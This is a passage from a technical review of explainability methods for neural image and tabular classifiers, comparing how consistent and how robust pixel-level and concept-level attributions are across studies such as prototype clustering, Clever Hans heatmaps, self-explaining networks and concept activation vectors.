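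The researchers applied the method to three image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. With eight prototypes per class, the "hen" images separated into brown, white and black hens, and the "ice bear" images into bears on ice, in water and against a grey background. A single prototype for "fireboat" showed boats spraying water, while more prototypes separated spraying boats from those not spraying.

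Some groups came from faults in the data. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class includes tigers, and its "passenger car" class, which is meant for railway carriages, includes buses and cars. It is reasonable for a network to use different channels for tigers and domestic cats, but this still increases the measured variation within the class. In the "carton" class, a separate group consisted of cats sitting in cartons, and the main prototype relied on a watermark that covered many of the pictures. Attributions can therefore agree across instances because the instances share a watermark.

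The user chooses the number of prototypes, as with the ten clusters that Nguyen and colleagues used for image synthesis, so getting eight groups is not evidence that the network has eight strategies. The mixture is also hard to fit because each prototype has few images. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so a full covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, but dividing about 1,300 training images among eight prototypes leaves roughly 160 for each. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance estimates become unstable when there are few images.

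They evaluated the prototypes on 20 ImageNet classes with several measures. Each cell below lists the values for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over layers. "LRP composite" uses LRP-z⁺ in the convolutional layers and LRP-ε in the fully connected ones.

| Scores used | Stability | Coverage | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 |
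| LRP composite | 98.1 / 99.0 / 99.0 | 42.3 / 56.5 / 50.2 | 21.0 / 22.8 / 14.0 |
| Maximum activation | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 |

To measure stability, the researchers fitted five prototypes to each of several subsets of the data, matched the prototypes across subsets, and computed the cosine similarity of each matched pair. A high score means that the same groups reappear when some of the images change. It does not mean that instances agree with one another, because individual images could still lie far from their prototypes. The measure is closer to refit stability, though the network stays the same.

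Sparseness measures how far a prototype is from weighting every channel equally. Activations have low sparseness, which probably helps their stability, because nearly uniform vectors resemble one another whatever the images show.

Coverage is more informative about single instances. The researchers took eight classes from one animal family, such as cats, computed a prototype for each, and assigned unseen images to the most likely one. With LRP-ε, 56 to 71 per cent of the assignments were correct, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing, so an image's relevance vector usually resembled those of its own class more than those of seven related classes. However, relevance depends on which class score is explained. If the researchers explained the score of each image's own class, that choice gave the relevance vectors information about the correct answer that the activations did not have. This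 may account for part of the gap between relevance and activation.

Their faithfulness test also bears on the removal experiments with class averages. They switched off channels in the order given by the prototype nearest to each image. With one prototype per class, this is close to a class-average ranking. Adding prototypes made no significant difference when they removed all the channels one by one, but it helped when they removed only the top 10 per cent. A class average may therefore rank the layer's channels well overall but be less reliable for the few that matter most for a particular image. The study did not test rankings based on each image's own scores, which would show how much is lost by using even the nearest prototype.

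*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applied the method to drone photographs of a flood. With four prototypes, the method separated a YOLOv6 network's car detections into white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group made up 11 per cent of the training samples. Its prototype had a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the average for all cars, so the class average was almost the exact opposite of the typical scores for this group.

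The paper interprets this as evidence of poor image quality. The negative sign could also come from arithmetic alone, because relevance adds up to the output score, and a detector's raw score can be negative when its confidence is low. The shares would then change sign even if the network used the same channels in the same proportions. The choice of layer probably also influenced the groups, since the car prototypes come from the start of the network, where channels tend to respond to colours and simple textures.

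The prototypes also helped identify a mistake in which the network labelled a roof window as a white car. The method marked this prediction as an outlier because a channel for the side windows of white vehicles had an unusually high share. In the same network, rankings by activation were only slightly better than random in removal tests, which agrees with the 2022 result.

### Inputs in which position carries meaning

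Pixel attributions are more likely to agree across instances if the same pixel shows the same thing in each one, which it rarely does in ordinary photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of the ship heatmaps highlighted the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put ships, but did not show that the network relied on these parts.

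The same study also found heatmaps that agreed closely across images. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset had a source tag, a line of text naming the photograph's origin, near the lower left corner. The heatmaps of one classifier, a Fisher vector model (an older type that is not a neural network), concentrated on this tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier could no longer recognise the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse". The heatmaps of a neural network trained for the same task concentrated on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its output.

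To find such patterns without inspecting every heatmap, Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered them in four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same size and shape.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which works from the similarities between pairs.
4. Look for a large jump in a sequence of numbers that the clustering produces, called eigenvalues. A large jump suggests that the groups are well separated.

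For the Fisher vector model, this produced four groups of horse pictures. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other equipment in another. In the remaining two groups, they highlighted the source tag, with portrait-oriented pictures in one group and landscape-oriented pictures in the other.

The tag probably appeared in two groups because its position varied once the pictures had the same shape. Leino and colleagues gave this explanation in 2018 for disagreement between pixel attributions, and it applies here even though the tag is always near the same corner. An internal unit that responded to the tag could have had the same high score in both groups.

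Clustering also exposed a fault in the neural network. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue, because the edge of the photograph was sky. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the padding, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. People who had looked through the heatmaps by hand had missed this.

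The video game Atari Pinball also has a fixed layout, with switches and flippers that stay in the same places, so one can compare heatmaps from different frames pixel by pixel. In a network that had learned to play the game, the heatmaps highlighted a few pixels that showed high-scoring switches, but not the flippers, throughout play. In Breakout, the ball and paddle move. To track their relevance during training, Lapuschkin and colleagues first worked out which pixels belonged to each object, then divided the object's mean relevance by the mean relevance of the whole frame. This gives each object one score regardless of its position, much as summing over a channel's grid does for an internal feature.

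### Registered brain scans and tables

Medical researchers can give brain scans a fixed layout through registration, which warps each scan to fit a standard template. Each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) then lies in roughly the same part of the brain in every scan. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* describes a heatmap for each patient in the same space as the input scan. If the scans are registered, averaging these heatmaps makes more sense than averaging heatmaps of ships.

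*Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* reports average heatmaps for networks that detect Alzheimer's disease. The average for patients shows high relevance in and around the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and around one of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. The average for healthy people shows little relevance anywhere, and the averages for women and men look much the same. A review, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, reports that three studies of Alzheimer's disease consistently identified the hippocampi and nearby parts of the temporal lobe. At least two of these studies used the same collection of scans, so the three findings are not fully independent.

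*Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* presents individual heatmaps for four people with the disease. All four show high relevance around the rear part of the ventricles and in the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. However, these were the correctly classified patients with the highest scores. The study notes that heatmaps are usually clearer for such patients, so those of four typical patients might have agreed less.

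Even after registration, one average may not describe a whole diagnostic group. *Identification of texture MRI brain abnormalities on first-episode psychosis* smoothed the heatmaps with a filter 10 millimetres wide, then clustered them within each group to find what they had in common. Smoothing reduces noise and small misalignments, but it also makes maps more alike if their relevant regions are close together but not the same.

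In a table of measurements, each column has the same meaning in every row, so attributions can be compared across rows without aligning them first. The attributions can still vary from row to row. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with the iris data, a well-known table of measurements of three species of flower. They trained two classifiers to separate one species from the other two using the width and length of the sepals, the leaf-like parts beneath the petals. The linear classifier relied on sepal width for every flower, while the nonlinear one relied on different combinations of width and length for different flowers.

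So fixed positions remove one cause of disagreement, but attributions can still differ because the network's response to one feature can depend on the values of the others, as the nonlinear classifier's did. The iris example is an illustration with only two features, so it provides little evidence of how much attributions vary in larger tables.

### What an average map can hide

Average attribution maps can agree closely even when individual maps do not. Djoumessi and Berens (2026) report figures for both in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina, and tested whether it used the same regions in five ethnic groups. They cropped every photograph to the circular view of the eye, which roughly aligns the images, but the small lesions that indicate the disease can still be in different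 places.

They computed a map of 16 by 16 squares for each photograph, scaled it to add up to 1, and compared maps by

$$\mathrm{ECS}(p,q) = 1 - \mathrm{JS}(p \,\|\, q)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With Score-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps without using gradients, the average maps of different ethnic groups had a similarity of 0.89 to 0.92 to each other. Individual maps had a similarity of only 0.53 to 0.57 to their own group's average. With a second, gradient-based method, the similarity was 0.85 to 0.88 between group averages and 0.43 to 0.50 between individual maps and their own group's average.

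To see how low the individual figures are, suppose every map puts all its weight on one of $K$ equally common places. The average is then spread evenly over the $K$ places, and a single map's similarity to it is 0.69 for two places, 0.54 for three and 0.45 for four. The retinal maps matched their average about as well as maps would in the three-place case. In that case, two groups of patients would still have identical averages, and so a similarity of 1.

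Djoumessi and Berens found that individual maps varied by about the same amount in every ethnic group, and they suggest that the agreement between averages is therefore not merely an artefact of averaging. This doesn't follow, because averaging can hide variation in every group even when the amount is the same in each.

The average maps agreed more closely for the second grade of the disease (0.87 to 0.90 with Score-CAM) than for the first (0.79 to 0.87). Djoumessi and Berens think this is because the lesions are easier to see at the second grade. Sample size may also have contributed, since averages of only a few maps can differ by chance. The lowest score, 0.79, was for Asian patients with first-grade disease, a group with 321 photographs. The test set was 15 per cent of the data, so it had about 48 of these, and the averages used only those that the network classified correctly.

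These maps come from a late layer of the network rather than from the input pixels. Scores for individual pixels would probably have agreed less, because they are noisier and can reflect a shift of a few pixels that a coarse map would miss.

### The same measure at different layers

If one study computes attributions for pixels and another for a late layer, their results may differ because of the method or the layer. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) separated these effects by applying each method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18.

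One study joined four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and used attribution methods to find which parts of the grid explained one of the classes. The localisation score is the fraction of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph, so a map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. At the input, the gradient-based methods spread positive attribution almost evenly across the four photographs. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's usual advantage came largely from the layer where it is normally applied.

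The grid also makes averaging more informative, because the correct location is always known. Rao and colleagues ranked each method's maps by localisation score, divided them into six groups from the best 2 per cent to the worst 2 per cent, and averaged the maps in each group. Most methods behaved consistently over a wide range of images but differed clearly at the extremes, which a single average would have hidden. Some maps in the worst group may have been correct, since the network receives the whole grid and might use the fur of one dog as evidence for another.

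Much of the disagreement at the input was noise. When Rao and colleagues blurred the integrated-gradients maps of VGG11, localisation improved greatly. The rank correlation between images' localisation scores at the input and their Grad-CAM scores at the last convolutional layer also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, so the input maps now did well and badly on largely the same images as the late-layer maps.

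The most effective filter was 257 pixels wide, wider than one photograph in the grid, though most of its weight was in the middle. Blurring this widely can show which photograph mattered but not which part of a car. Blurring was also less reliable for the gradient multiplied by the input, where it helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet18 or VGG11 with batch normalisation.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing both levels, because it uses the same images and the same measure at the input and inside the network. But it measures only where the attribution lies. At an internal layer, Rao and colleagues combine the channels and keep the positions, whereas testing the 2018 claim requires keeping the channels separate. A map could be perfectly localised on every car even if the network used a wheel channel for one and a grille channel for another.

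*FaCT* instead tests whether a concept marks similar things in different images. Its consistency score compares the marked regions using features from DINOv2, a separate image network, and subtracts the score of a random concept. The score would not reveal that a concept mattered a great deal for one car and hardly at all for another.

None of these studies uses the same statistic to measure how much pixel attributions and unit attributions vary across the same instances, although such a study may exist. The 2022 study of explanation variation could have done so with little extra work, because one pass of layer-wise relevance propagation gives both kinds of score. Dreyer and colleagues say that pixel heatmaps are known to be noisy, citing earlier work, but do not measure the noise themselves.

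Their formula would need to change before it could compare pixels with channels. If the scores in each layer add up to 100 per cent, the average score is about 98 times smaller for 50,176 pixels than for 512 channels. The standard deviation would usually be much smaller for pixels too, so pixels would look more consistent than channels even if the pixel maps of different instances had nothing in common. The consistency ratio or the average cosine similarity between pairs of instances would avoid this problem, because neither depends on the overall scale of the scores.

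## Perturbation tests: what happens when one input changes slightly

A perturbation test slightly alters one instance, such as by adding faint noise, and measures how much its attribution changes. It tests local robustness. Attributions can be locally robust without agreeing across different instances of a class, and the reverse is also possible.

In the four-pixel example, faint noise leaves the pixel influences unchanged, but the influences for a wheel on the left have nothing in common with those for a wheel on the right. Influences can also be consistent across instances yet sensitive to small changes in the input. Suppose a unit's influence is $1 + 0.05\sin(1000x)$ for an input $x$. It stays within 5 per cent of 1 on every instance, so the consistency ratio is about 0.999, but near some inputs the influence changes 50 times as fast as $x$ does.

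Perturbation tests still matter for the 2018 claim, because unstable scores are one possible reason two cars' pixel maps disagree. Researchers also often recommend concepts because they expect them to be more robust than pixels, and these tests can check whether they are.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure the robustness of an attribution $A$ at an instance $x$ by

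$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert A(x)-A(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the attribution scores per unit of change in the input, among all inputs $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original input $x$. It describes the worst case, not the typical one. A program has to search for the worst $x'$ and may miss it, so the result can be too low but not too high. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, the search covers only real instances within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

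The four-pixel function, $f(x) = 2\max(x_1+x_2,\; x_3+x_4)$, shows how the estimate behaves. At $(1,1,0,0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is zero, because no change that small can make the right-hand sum the larger one. Now take a picture with a wheel in both places, $(1,1,1,0.99)$. The left sum is 2 and the right sum is 1.99, so the influences are $(2,2,0,0)$. Raising $x_4$ by 0.02 makes the right sum larger and the influences become $(0,0,2,2)$. The difference between the two has length 4, so the ratio is

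$$\frac{4}{0.02} = 200$$

although the output has only risen from 4 to 4.02. Lowering $x_1$ and $x_2$ and raising $x_3$ and $x_4$, each by just over 0.0025, is a change of length 0.005 and brings the ratio to almost 800. The unit after the maximum has an influence of 2 throughout, so its estimate is zero.

The same ratio is only 2 for the two original pictures, one with the wheel on the left and one with it on the right. Their influences also differ by a length of 4, but the pictures are 2 apart. Two members of a class can therefore disagree completely even when the Lipschitz constant is low.

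The estimate increases without limit as the two sums get closer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a fixed limit on this ratio among the axioms researchers have proposed for attributions, and notes that raw gradient maps do not satisfy it in practice.

### Results for input-level methods

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods. Four were the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The other three, LIME, occlusion and SHAP, change the input and observe how the output changes. Occlusion covers parts of the picture, and SHAP averages each feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

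On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, adding random noise to a digit barely changed the predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably, especially those from LIME and occlusion. A search for the worst-case changes to 100 digits found instability in every method, most of all in LIME. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an almost identical copy. The classifier gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 on the original and 0.7307 on the copy, but the gradient maps were very different. The search was too slow to repeat on many large photographs, so this example doesn't show how common such cases are.

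The ranking of the methods is less certain than the general finding. The search had 40 attempts for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the other methods, so LIME's true worst case could be even worse. But doubling all of a method's scores also doubles its estimate, which favours methods that produce small scores.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable if the network is not. They imagine a classifier that uses features of the object on every instance and also uses background noise on some. Someone debugging the classifier would want the explanation to include the noise, while someone trying to understand the objects would want only the features that the classifier uses consistently. In the second case, the method imposes the stability, so the stability would be weak evidence about the network.

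More recent results for pixels look contradictory. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested three gradient-based methods on 184 images. Slight noise reordered the pixels almost arbitrarily, with sensitivity scores between 0.91 and 1.09, where 0 means that the map did not change. By contrast, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, report a stability of 0.9921 out of 1 for integrated gradients on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Their score is

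$$\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the original attribution and the attributions of noisy copies. A score of 0.9921 means that $\Delta$ is about 0.008. That is a small distance, but the individual pixel scores may also be small, and an average can hide bad cases that a search would find. One of their tables also lists a negative average distance, which is impossible, so their figures need some caution.

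Both studies warn that a map that ignores the image gets a perfect score here too. Sengupta and colleagues illustrate this by training a simple model on the features each method ranks highest. The model predicted nothing from the features of a constant explanation ($R^2$ = −0.0002) but reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 with those from gradient times input, although that method's explanations scored only 0.21 for stability from one time step to the next.

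Researchers can also make pixel attributions more robust without using concepts. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports noise several orders of magnitude lower than competing methods, and the methods rank similarly in its stability tests. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses many noisy copies of an image to get guarantees for pixel attributions. The poor robustness of raw gradient maps is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer concepts.

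### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, build robustness into the network itself. They start from a linear model, let its coefficients depend on the input, and replace the pixels with concepts:

$$f(x) = \theta(x)\cdot h(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

One part of the network computes the concept values $h(x)$, another computes a coefficient $\theta_i(x)$ for each concept, and the last part adds up the products. If the wheel concept has a value of 3 and a coefficient of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the score for "car". The explanation consists of these values and coefficients.

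Without further restrictions, the coefficients could be as erratic as any deep network's output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore want them to change little when the concept values change little:

$$\lVert\theta(x)-\theta(x_0)\rVert \le L\,\lVert h(x)-h(x_0)\rVert$$

They considered requiring this for all pairs of inputs with a single $L$, which would have limited the disagreement between any two cars with similar concept values, but rejected that as too restrictive. Instead, they require it only for inputs near $x_0$, with an $L$ that may vary. The design is therefore meant to provide local robustness and does not guarantee consistency across different members of a class.

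To train for this, they use the chain rule. If the coefficients were constant, the gradient of $f$ would be $\theta^\top J_h$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of $h$. The penalty is the distance from that ideal:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x)\rVert$$

By the product rule, the difference inside the bars is $h(x)^\top J_\theta(x)$, the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the coefficients. Training minimises the classification error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, so a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on stability. The penalty is meant to make $\theta$ behave like the internal influence of Leino and colleagues, with the slice at $h$.

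The penalty does not fully guarantee this. If two concepts both have a value of 1 and one coefficient rises exactly as fast as the other falls, the changes cancel and the penalty is zero.

They argue for concepts over pixels because people rarely think in pixels. A doctor looking for a tumour, for example, considers whether the tissue is rugged or elongated. They add that pixel explanations are often noisy, respond to artefacts nobody can see, and can change when someone adds a constant to the whole input. These arguments concern readability and robustness, whereas the 2018 argument was that one concept can appear in many places.

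### Concepts or the penalty?

In worst-case tests on several datasets, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found self-explaining networks consistently and substantially more stable than LIME, SHAP and the gradient-based methods. The supplement shows that concepts cannot explain all of this advantage. For COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants and their risk scores, and for the standard UCI tables, they set $h(x) = x$, so the "concepts" were the raw columns. Any advantage on these tables therefore had to come from the penalty or another part of the design.

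| Units of the explanation | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw columns (COMPAS, breast cancer) | Less stable | More stable |
| Learned concepts (handwritten digits) | Highly variable, sometimes contradictory | More stable |
| Raw pixels (handwritten digits) | Existing methods unstable | No result reported |

The digit network learned its concepts by having to reconstruct each picture from a few values. The researchers described each concept by the digits that gave it the highest values, and one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes. But learned concepts were not enough to make the explanation robust. Without the penalty, slight changes to the same digit still produced very different and sometimes contradictory coefficients. A small penalty, with $\lambda = 2\times10^{-4}$, made them steadier.

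The penalty lowered the digit network's test accuracy only slightly, from 99.11 per cent without it to 98.7 per cent at the strongest setting, $\lambda = 1$.

The table has no result for a digit network with $h(x) = x$ and the same penalty. The design allows this test, which would settle whether concepts add anything beyond the effect of the penalty.

One example from COMPAS compares two people whose records differ only in whether they are African American. The network trained with the penalty gave more consistent explanations for the two than the network trained without it. This comes a little closer to comparing instances, but the two records are almost identical, unlike two photographs of different cars.

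### How the denominator can reverse a comparison

Another complication is that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's robustness test divides the change in a self-explaining network's coefficients by the change in the concept values, but divides the change in the other methods' scores by the change in the input. These denominators are the same where $h(x) = x$, but they differ for the digits.

Suppose slight noise changes a picture by 0.1, its pixel scores by 0.2, its concept scores by 0.1 and its concept values by 0.02. This gives the following ratios.

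| Divided by | Pixel scores | Concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the picture | 2 | 1 |
| Change in the concept values | 10 | 5 |
| Change at each level's own inputs | 2 | 5 |

The concept scores are twice as stable as the pixel scores when both levels use the same denominator, but less than half as stable when each level uses its own. If the encoder amplified the noise so that the concept values moved by 0.5, the concept ratio in the last row would be 0.2, and the concept scores would look ten times as stable as the pixel scores even though neither set of scores had changed.

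The ratio also depends on the scale of the concepts, just as influence in GoogleNet depended on the scale of a filter's activations. Making every concept value ten times as large and every coefficient a tenth as large leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the ratio by 100.

A network with a single hidden unit shows how misleading this can be. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) considers $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. Its stability depends on how sharply $H$ curves and how large the weights are:

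$$\lVert A(x)-A(x')\rVert \le \sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The influence of the hidden unit $z = w\cdot x$ is $H'(z)$, and the pixel scores are $H'(z)$ times the fixed weights $w$, so a 10 per cent change in one is a 10 per cent change in the other. But if $\lVert w\rVert = 10$ and the largest curvature of $H$ is 0.25, the pixel scores can change by up to 25 per unit change in the input, while the unit's influence can change by at most 0.25 per unit change in $z$. The unit appears a hundred times more stable only because of the size of the weights.

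Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, avoid part of the problem by using percentage changes in the scores. Their measures have the form

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{A(x)-A(x')}{A(x)} \right\rVert}{D(x,x')}$$

The division in the numerator applies to each score separately, and $x'$ must receive the same label as $x$. Three choices of $D$ give three measures:

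- **Relative input stability** uses the percentage change in the input.
- **Relative representation stability** uses the percentage change in a hidden layer's activations.
- **Relative output stability** uses the change in the class scores before the final softmax, without converting it to a percentage.

Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation. In practice $D$ also has a small minimum, to prevent division by zero.

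The representation measure uses the network's internal state because a slight change to the input can make the network reach the same label through different neurons. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the explanation should then change as well. That change would worsen the method's score on the input measure, while the representation measure allows for it.

One study tested input-level methods on three tables of personal data, covering credit applicants, criminal defendants and people's incomes. It used 100 people from each table and 50 slightly altered copies of each person's record. Its three measures divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the model's internal representation or its output. The median was always lowest for the input measure. Since all three measures have the same numerator, this reflects the denominators more than the explanations. SmoothGrad was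 the most stable method by the representation and output measures, with an average lead of 12.7 per cent.

Percentages can also exaggerate changes in negligible scores, since a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a change of 100 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues did not score internal units. A fair comparison of the two levels would need to use the same perturbations and the same $D$ for both.

### ConceptSMILE on retinal images

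In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested how robust concepts are in photographs of the retina. They used 40 images, ten from each of four public collections, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Two systems, which they call pathways, reported on each concept: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answers written questions about a picture.

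The main procedure works as follows:

1. Record each pathway's response for each concept on the original image.
2. Divide the image into about seven regions, and make 50 copies with different combinations of regions blacked out.
3. Record how much each concept's response changes on each copy.
4. Train a small model to predict that change from the list of hidden regions, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

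The small model shows which regions each concept response depends on. To test stability, the researchers added a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service to the image and compared the explanations before and after. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. A value of 1 means the explanation did not change. The ranges below cover the four collections.

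| Concept | MedSAM, date | MedSAM, logo | Vision-language, date | Vision-language, logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Blood vessels | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |

MedSAM's explanations were very stable for the optic disc and much less stable for lesions, while the vision-language model showed nearly the opposite pattern. An unrelated logo in the corner changed most of MedSAM's explanation for the blood vessels. Explanations can therefore be quite fragile even for concepts with clear medical names.

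The exact figures are less reliable than this pattern. Many are 0.43, 0.67 or 1.00, the index values for two sets of five items that share three, four or all five. Replacing a single item would lower the index from 1.00 to 0.67. Averages over ten images would be unlikely to repeat these values so often, so some of the figures may describe single images.

Results differed on other measures. The small model predicted MedSAM's responses better than the vision-language model's (average $R^2$ of 0.85 versus 0.51). To measure faithfulness, the researchers correlated how strongly a mask affected a concept's region with how much the response changed. With one of their two ways of weighting the copies, the correlation for blood vessels was higher in the vision-language model (0.58 to 0.71) than in MedSAM (0.13 to 0.50), but for lesions it was higher in MedSAM (0.41 to 0.62 versus 0.18 to 0.45). Mollapour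 and colleagues conclude that no pathway or concept was best on every measure.

The paper also reports how accurately the explanations located each structure, but several of the figures for the vision-language model also appear in the table of $R^2$ values for a different collection. This looks like a copying error, so it is safer not to rely on that comparison.

The study bears only indirectly on the 2018 claim because it explains why a pathway's output indicated a lesion, not how much the lesion mattered to a diagnosis. It tests the lower part of the sliced network, $h$, which computes the concepts, whereas a concept-level attribution describes how the upper part, $g$, uses them. The study also doesn't compare its results with pixel attributions for a diagnosis.

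### Concept bottlenecks and ordinary classifiers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the pixel and concept attributions of one network under the same perturbations and with the same denominator. The closest is *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compares the predictions of an ordinary ResNet-50 with those of a concept bottleneck model built on the same network. This kind of model first scores a fixed list of named concepts, such as features of a bird's plumage, and then chooses the label from those scores alone.

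The researchers altered pictures with an image generator, either by adding noise to its internal code, which changes the picture smoothly, or by switching some concepts on or off before it produced the picture. In the bird test, which used 15 concepts, the bottleneck model changed its label more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength of either change. After correction for multiple tests, only the difference for five switched concepts remained statistically significant.

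On RIVAL-10, a simpler set of ten classes, both models were almost perfectly stable with the original 18 concepts. With longer lists and the largest number of switched concepts, the bottleneck model's rate of label changes was slightly lower than the other model's with 27 concepts (9.29 against 9.42) but higher with 36 (3.11 against 2.65).

Deliberate attacks on the bird models also gave mixed results. The bottleneck model was harder to fool through the generator's code but easier to fool through the concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes attacks on both the inputs and the concepts of such models, and regards the concepts as more vulnerable.

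Zhang and colleagues found that the number of concepts that changed was a poor predictor of whether the label would change, and that the distance the model's own concept scores moved was a better one. An attribution that includes those scores, such as conductance, would change when they move. Influence would not change if the class scores are weighted sums of the concept scores, just as they are weighted sums of the units in a last hidden layer.

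## Repeated training and repeated concept fitting

Researchers have to choose or extract concepts, whereas an image's pixels are given. The concept attributions for two images of cars might therefore agree only because of the set of concepts used, and choosing or extracting the concepts again might produce a different set.

A layer with two units illustrates the problem. Let the output be the sum of the two activations, which are $(2, 0)$ on instance A and $(0, 2)$ on instance B. Gradient times activation gives the units scores of $(2, 0)$ on A and $(0, 2)$ on B, so the consistency ratio is 0.5. Now describe the same activations by two other directions, the sum and the difference of the units:

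$$u_1 = \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{(1, -1)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The output changes only along $u_1$, and both instances have the same activation along it, so the scores are $(2, 0)$ on both instances. The ratio is therefore 1, although the network is the same and both descriptions reproduce its activations exactly. Influence is less sensitive to the choice of description. Its ratio is 1 in both, because rotating the directions preserves the lengths of the influence vectors and the angles between them.

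### Concept activation vectors

The usual way to fit a direction to a chosen concept, such as "striped", has four steps:

1. Collect pictures that show stripes, and random pictures for comparison. Together these are the probe dataset.
2. Run all of them through the network and record the activations $h(x)$ at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. This is the concept activation vector $v$.

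TCAV then measures how fast the class score rises when the activations of a picture $x$ move in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive, so it roughly measures consistency across instances. A score near 0 or 1 means that $S(x)$ has the same sign for almost all the pictures, and a score of 0.5 means that the pictures are evenly split.

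Agreement between instances can mean little, as the last hidden layer shows. The gradient there is the same set of weights for every instance, so the TCAV score must be 0 or 1 for almost any vector, including a random one. Fitting the vector again could change the score from 0 to 1, with all instances agreeing both times.

### Different comparison pictures

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied what happens when the concept pictures stay fixed and only the random pictures change. They assume that the fitted vector $\beta_N$ approaches a limit $\beta_\infty$ as the number $N$ of random pictures grows. Under some further mild conditions, they prove that

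$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The variance of the vector therefore falls as $1/N$, so using ten times as many random pictures reduces it to a tenth. The researchers tested this on image classifiers, a table of incomes, text models and models that combine images with text. For each $N$ between 10 and 300, they fitted 50 vectors and measured their spread, and the variance fell at about the predicted rate.

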